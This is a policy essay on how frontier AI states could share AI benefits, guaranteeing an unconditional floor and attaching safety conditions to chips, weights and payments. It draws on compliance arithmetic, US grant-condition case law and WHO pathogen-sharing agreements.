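A country that gets the benefits whatever it does has less reason to help pay for safety. Suppose ten countries can each spend $100 million on preventing AI accidents, and each country's spending would save each of the ten $30 million, or $300 million in total. A country that pays gets back only $30 million from its own spending, so it does better by leaving the work to others. A frontier state could change this by offering more than $70 million in benefits to each country that contributed. If it gave every country the same benefits unconditionally, none would have a new reason to contribute.

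A frontier state also cannot bargain with something it has already given away. Stafford and Trager point out that a laggard which receives a single large payment to stop racing can take the money and keep racing. They also discuss civilian nuclear technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements. Stafford and Trager cite the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, who found that the prospect of receiving the technology then persuaded some countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the suppliers had kept helping everyone, those countries might have stayed out.

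An unconditional promise can weaken other threats too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how companies might hold back now because breaking the arrangement would lead to an all-out race later. A competitor with a guaranteed share of the winner's gains has less to fear from that race. It also has less to gain from winning, so the promise could make restraint easier or harder to maintain.

These losses occur only if the conditions would have worked. Dropping a condition does not reduce safety if the recipient could have turned to a free Chinese model, or if the frontier state would never have punished a useful ally for breaking it. It reduces safety only a little if the recipient had no AI programme to restrain. The largest losses come from giving scarce and valuable benefits to capable governments that would have agreed to limits in exchange and kept to them.

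### Which benefits are safe to give freely

Narrow applications are the easiest to share without conditions. A model that reads chest X-rays cannot help anyone train a more powerful one, and fixes for insecure software make everyone safer. A few governments might accept an audit to get these tools, but enforcing that condition would mean leaving clinics without diagnoses or computers open to attack in countries that refused. A frontier state should be more willing to pay for people who can install and maintain the tools than to negotiate conditions for sharing them.

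Giving money to a poor country without an AI programme carries little direct risk, though officials may steal it. A rival in the AI race can spend the money on chips, so a large upfront payment would be a mistake if the aim was to slow the race. A share of future profits would be better, since the rival would get it only if the race ended without a catastrophe. Such a share could make both sides more careful without any inspections, but only if it was very large and the loser believed it would be paid.

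For *hosted model access*, most of the protection comes from safeguards and from rules for individual users, which a provider can keep without imposing conditions on governments. Such conditions would add little for an ordinary model, since the recipient could use an open one instead. A lead of a few months matters for the newest models that find software flaws, so a provider has reason to give vetted defenders access before everyone else.

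Dropping conditions reduces safety most when the benefit being shared is chips. Chips are scarce enough to persuade a government to accept limits in return for them, and inspections can reveal when a hospital's cluster has started training a new competitor's model. A provider that gives chips unconditionally may find out only later. Conditions matter much less for a few machines given to a university, since nobody could train a frontier model on them and inspections would cost more than they were worth.

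A model's weights are the most dangerous thing to give away when the model is both powerful and new. Conditions can help before the handover, by ensuring that the recipient can store the weights securely, but they do little afterwards. A signed treaty does not make it safe to give a government a model that would be too dangerous if that government later broke its promises. Requiring a signature also protects almost nothing once thousands of people have downloaded an equally capable model.

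## Designs that combine a guaranteed share with conditions

A frontier state could give some benefits to every country whatever its government does, and offer others only in return for safety measures. The guaranteed part is an *unconditional floor*, a share that a country keeps even if it fails to comply with those measures.

The guaranteed floor would include anything people have a claim to and anything harmless to give. A model that only reads chest X-rays meets both criteria. Back pay for people who labelled training data qualifies because it is a debt, and a fix for insecure software qualifies because it is harmless, even if nobody has a claim to it. The conditional additions above the floor would be benefits that are dangerous without precautions, such as large clusters of chips, and payments for restraint, such as grants to a state that accepts a compute limit.

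Some benefits are owed to people but dangerous to share, such as a model that can help design vaccines as well as pathogens. Patients have a claim to protection from disease, not to the model, so a frontier state could run the model at home and send them the vaccines it helps design.

Parts of the floor could begin at once. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health and farming while governments debate the rest. They also suggest advance-market commitments, in which a donor promises to buy a useful product if somebody develops it. They chose these projects for their low risk, but a list based on what people have a claim to would look much the same.

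### How large the floor can be

In the earlier model of compliance, a member of a safety scheme receives a benefit worth B, pays C to meet the conditions, and loses B with probability q if it cheats. If a floor worth u is guaranteed, a cheat can lose only B − u. The member therefore complies if

q(B − u) ≥ C,

so the floor can be no larger than

B − C/q.

Let B be 10 and C be 4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the largest floor is 10 − 8 = 2. If they catch 80%, it is 10 − 5 = 5. The higher detection rate lets the frontier state guarantee more than twice as much without giving governments a reason to cheat. A less burdensome condition also raises the largest floor, as the table shows.

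| Chance of detection (q) | Largest floor if compliance costs 4 | Largest floor if compliance costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 8 |

These limits apply only if the total stays at 10. With 50% detection and a cost of 4, the frontier state has to keep 8 units conditional, but it can add a floor of any size if it is willing to pay for it. If a country's people have a claim to benefits worth 5, the state should not cut their guaranteed share to 2 because its inspections are unreliable. It could raise the total to 13, improve the inspections or settle for a condition that costs the country less to meet.

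The model measures benefits by their worth to the government, which may differ from their worth to its people. A frontier state that guarantees an AI model for tuberculosis gives up little leverage over a dictator who does not care about patients, but more over a government that does.

Rival suppliers and unfair penalties both lower the largest floor that still deters cheating. Suppose the provider detects 80% of cheating. If a government caught cheating can turn to a rival whose offer is worth 3 on top of the floor, the largest floor falls from 5 to 2. If there is no rival but the provider wrongly punishes 20% of the members that comply, it falls from 5 to about 3.3, because members then gain less from complying.

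The model also treats the guaranteed floor and the conditional additions as separate, although the floor may change how much the additions are worth. A country with good free AI models might not care much about getting a newer one. But a country with reliable electricity and trained engineers can do more with chips, so a floor that provides electricity and training could make an offer of chips more attractive.

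If the state that provides a guaranteed share can cancel it at will, the recipient remains under that state's domination, however generous the terms. To protect the share, the provider could give clinics their own copy of a narrow model, pay for several years of support in advance, or hand the money to a fund it doesn't control. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund in which a group of governments buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad. Payments would grow with the industry, and no parliament would have to approve them each year. But they could also collapse with the share price, so a health ministry would be unwise to rely on them for nurses' salaries.

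### Five tests for a fair condition

A frontier state could provide the guaranteed share and still attach bad conditions to all benefits beyond it. Five tests would rule out most of these conditions, though each test has a drawback.

The condition should concern a danger from the thing shared. A frontier state has reason to inspect a large cluster of chips even if it wants nothing else from the owner, but it has no such reason to inspect a country's data centres before sending medicine. Payment for restraint is slightly different because the money is not the source of the danger, so the condition should concern the activity that the payment is meant to replace.

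The frontier state may offer whatever the recipient prefers in exchange for restraint, as long as it does not already owe the recipient what it is offering. Diplomats can therefore still trade unlike things, as they routinely do. This matters because a government with no interest in chips may sign a safety agreement only in return for something unrelated.

*A condition on sharing should bind frontier states too.* Officials who must live under a rule have a reason to keep its burden low and to drop it when the danger passes. Defenders of unequal rules are right that countries differ too much in capability to have identical duties, but the same standard can still apply to all of them. If inspectors can enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi, they should also be able to enter one in Texas that holds the same chips.

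*Recipients should help to write the conditions*, because they know what burdens compliance would place on them. If an official in Washington required every data centre to report its chips' activity hourly, honest operators in a country with daily power cuts would break the rule every day. Dennis and colleagues also expect that schemes designed without recipients would win less support. But they concede that the UN often moves too slowly for AI, and the governments taking part may not represent their own poor. A frontier state facing an urgent danger could impose a temporary rule that lapses after, say, 18 months unless recipients agree to renew it.

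*An independent body should judge breaches*, because the provider may profit from finding one. The same body should decide when benefits resume, because the International Monetary Fund's leading members used similar decisions to favour their friends. The supplier of a hosted model could still act first. For example, it might suspend an account at once if it suspected pathogen research, but it would have to give a panel its reasons within three days and restore access after 14 days unless the panel agreed with the suspension. This would let the supplier stop an attack without letting it shut down a customs service over a trade dispute.

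Secret evidence is the main difficulty. If a frontier state learned of a hidden cluster from a spy, it could not safely show the recipient how it knew. Panel members could examine the evidence in private, but the recipient would then have to answer the accusation without seeing all the evidence.

*Withdrawal should be gradual, open to appeal, and spare essential services.* Inspectors make mistakes, and a ministry that relies on a foreign system needs time to replace it. But gradual withdrawal weakens the deterrent. If the provider removes a quarter of the conditional benefits at once and another quarter every three months, a government that cheats loses an average of only 62.5% of them over the first year. For a government that looks no further ahead than a year, an 80% chance of detection then deters no better than a 50% chance with immediate withdrawal, and the largest floor drops from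 5 to 2. The provider can restore some of the deterrent by stopping dangerous deliveries immediately, such as the next shipment of chips, and phasing out only what people have come to depend on.

### How American courts limit conditions on grants

American judges have argued for decades about whether a condition is related closely enough to the money it is attached to. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold highway money from states with a low drinking age. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in the opinion, excerpted in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, that conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to choose knowingly, and not breach other parts of the Constitution. He added that conditions might also be illegitimate if they were unrelated to the federal interest in the programme.

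Rehnquist thought the drinking age was directly related to safe travel, a main purpose of highway money. Young people were driving to neighbouring states where they could drink legally, and then driving home. In *Dissenting Opinion (O'Connor)*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1987) called the law an attempt to regulate the sale of liquor. She pointed out that it stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive, and that teenagers caused only a small part of the country's drunk driving.

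The two justices disagreed about how close the connection had to be. If a government describes the purpose of a benefit broadly enough, almost any condition is related to it. A frontier state could say that all its AI programmes exist to promote "safe AI", and a compute limit would then count as related to sharing an X-ray model. It is safer to judge the connection by the particular thing shared and what could go wrong with it.

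Even a loose test excludes some conditions. In September 2025 a federal court ruled against immigration conditions that the Department of Homeland Security had attached to grants for disaster relief, fire safety and dam safety. The court found the conditions unrelated to most of the programmes, and coercive because states relied on the grants for billions of dollars, according to the ruling as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). That November, in a case brought by 20 states, the US District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2025) vacated a condition that required states to help enforce immigration law in order to receive transport grants. The court held that the condition "bears no reasonable relationship" to transport programmes, as reported in JURIST's *US federal judge vacates immigration condition for federal transportation funding*. The government later dropped its appeal,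 according to ENR's *DOJ abandons appeal cementing ruling on DOT grant conditions*.

The law that creates a programme can limit the conditions a government later attaches to it. *Trump can't hold terror funds 'hostage' to coerce election reforms* (Klasfeld, 2026) describes a dispute over $200 million in counterterrorism grants. The administration wanted to withhold 20% from places that refused to change how they ran elections. Judge Amir Ali ruled in September 2026 that Congress had authorised the programme to prepare for terrorism, whether or not the election changes were a good idea. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly write down what each benefit is for, which would make it harder for a later government to add demands.

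The size of the penalty matters as well as its subject. *Coercion, Compulsion, and Conditional Spending* notes that in the 2012 Medicaid case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the court voted seven to two to reject the threat to states' existing funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) points out that Chief Justice John Roberts declined to say where the line would fall for threats to less than 10% of a state's budget.

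The court's remedy is more useful for sharing AI's benefits than its arithmetic. According to the website PolicyRisk, states could refuse to expand Medicaid and keep the money they already had. The judges in effect split one package in two, with the old programme as a floor and the new money as a conditional addition.

A floor based on what recipients already get would give nothing to a country that has never received anything. Protecting a government's freedom to refuse also does not protect its people. For example, ten US states had not expanded Medicaid by 2025, and many of their poorest residents had no insurance. These are reasons to base the floor on what people have a claim to, and to deliver it even where their government wants no deal.

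### Virus samples and vaccines

Governments at the World Health Organization (WHO) took four years to reach an agreement after Indonesia refused to share bird flu samples. Talks stalled in 2009 because developing countries wanted the standard contract for transferring samples to include benefits and developed countries did not, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*. In 2011 they agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which aims to put virus sharing and benefit sharing "on an equal footing", according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*.

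Under the framework, countries send samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. A vaccine company that wants a sample from the network signs a binding contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that manufacturers typically promise to donate, or sell at an affordable price, at least 10% of the vaccine they make during a pandemic. Because the contracts are signed in advance, WHO does not have to start negotiating after people begin to fall ill.

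WHO has signed more than 100 such contracts, which cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, and has collected $350 million from companies, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. It has used the framework to support 86 countries. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls it the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. Huvos has an interest in praising the framework because she runs it, but it is hard to name another like it.

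The promises have not yet been tested in a flu pandemic, and a panicked government might stop its manufacturers from exporting vaccine. *Navigating the policy landscape* also notes that the contracts' definition of materials does not include genetic sequence data. A company that can work from a published sequence may not need a sample, and so may not need to sign a contract. Open-weight models weaken conditions on model access in much the same way. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* adds that WHO, the middleman, has turned out to have less bargaining power than negotiators had hoped.

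The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other diseases. Its text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets a target for participating manufacturers to supply WHO with 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. Manufacturers must donate at least half of that. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply 10 million, including at least 5 million free.

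WHO would distribute the products by risk and need. The binding duties fall on manufacturers, and a patient's priority does not depend on whether her government shared a sample. This comes close to a guaranteed share. All parts of the system must also start at the same time, so that neither side has to deliver first and trust the other to follow. A country that closes an AI project in return for decades of payments does not have this protection.

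Governments left the details to an annex that they have not yet agreed on, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The Africa Group's model would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they provide, and would bind users early. The European Union's would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access. European negotiators worry that strict contracts from the first stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users out of the system.

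On the other side, South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that states cannot accept a binding duty to share if companies may choose whether to give anything back. In November, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (quoted in Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). By mid-November the annex was still unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments repeated their commitment to complete it by May 2027.

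The delay is partly a result of letting recipients help write the rules, and it may be worthwhile if they then follow them. But the agreement cannot operate without the annex, so the guaranteed vaccines are held up until the contracts are settled. An AI agreement could avoid this by starting the guaranteed share first and giving negotiators more time for the rest. Poorer countries might well insist on this, because most of them have nothing in AI that frontier states need as much as vaccine makers need samples.

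### The tests applied to five conditions

A provider might limit a hosted tuberculosis-detection model to members of a compute treaty. Joining the treaty would not reduce any danger the model poses, so the condition fails the hazard test, and it counts as a threat under the earlier two-by-two table. The model belongs in the guaranteed share. The provider could still require clinics to protect patients' records and report wrong diagnoses, because these rules address risks from the model itself. An independent panel and a slow withdrawal of access would make the treaty condition less cruel, but it would still be unrelated to those risks.

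**Chips with location checks.** A location check times a chip's reply to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes rewarding chips that have such features. His proposal built on the chip diffusion rule, which the US government has since abandoned. A company in a less trusted country, a group that included India and Singapore, would be able to buy up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence if the chips had certified security features, but only 200 if they didn't.

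The condition concerns the real danger that somebody will smuggle the chips to a country under embargo. The check reveals only the broad area where a chip is located, not what it is computing, so it is less intrusive than an inspection but can't show whether the owner is training a prohibited model. Burga thinks faking the reply would be very hard on a large scale. Taking a chip offline is easy but would arouse suspicion.

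The proposal does worse on the other tests. American officials would certify the chips and could revoke the certificate, and the lower cap would not apply to American buyers. Buyers could already get 1,700 chips, so offering that many would be a reward only in comparison with the new limit of 200. A fairer version would put the checks on every advanced chip, including those in the United States, since smugglers can buy chips there too. It would also let an independent body investigate missing replies, because a chip in Malawi may fail to reply after a power cut. Burga also discusses chips that slow down when a licence lapses, and the case for independent control is much stronger for those.

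**Frontier weights for states that meet security standards.** The security requirement is closely tied to the hazard, which is theft of the weights. Suppose each site holding a copy has a 2% chance of theft each year. If ten countries each keep their own copy and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18%. Ten neighbours could keep that chance at 2% by sharing one well-guarded site, which would also cost each of them less.

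Recipients could fairly demand that the developer's own buildings meet the same standard for storing the weights securely. They could also ask for help with the cost, since otherwise the safety rule would exclude those who can't afford to comply. Gradual withdrawal hardly applies, because nobody can take the weights back once they are shared. If the worry is that the recipient's own government would misuse the model, secure storage would not prevent this, and the frontier state should keep the weights.

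**A cash dividend for treaty members only.** Whether this is fair depends on what the cash is for. If it pays governments for accepting a compute limit, the condition is part of the deal. Even then, a state outside the treaty should also receive the cash if it keeps to the limit and admits inspectors, because it provides the same safety as a member. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer set a precedent by exempting non-members that complied with its limits from its trade restrictions. Members may also keep the proceeds for themselves if they paid into the fund, as in an insurance pool.

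If the dividend is instead a return on humanity's contribution to AI, or help for people in need, then it also belongs to people whose governments never signed. One fund could both guarantee people a share and reward governments for complying. With $50 a year for each person in poor countries, it might pay $20 directly to every individual, whatever their government does, and $30 per head to governments that observe the limit. If a government cheated, it would lose the $30 per head, but its people would still get their $20. One problem Dennis and colleagues mention is that large direct payments would have outsiders deciding how to allocate resources inside another country.

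A frontier state could offer model access in return for votes at the United Nations. Governments do buy influence there. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held a rotating seat on the Security Council. But a vote on a border dispute, for example, would not make any model safer. The condition also could not sensibly bind both sides unless the frontier state agreed to vote as the recipient wished. Having a perfectly impartial panel check how each ambassador voted would not make the demand any better.

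A frontier state owes nobody a discount on its newest model and may offer one only to its friends, but it may not treat anything in the guaranteed share this way. If it gives the discount in return for UN votes, it is making an ordinary political trade and should not list the votes among its safety conditions. A vote for a resolution supporting AI inspections would come closest to a safety condition. The state would still do better to ask for the inspections themselves, because a government can vote for them at the UN and keep inspectors out of its own data centres.
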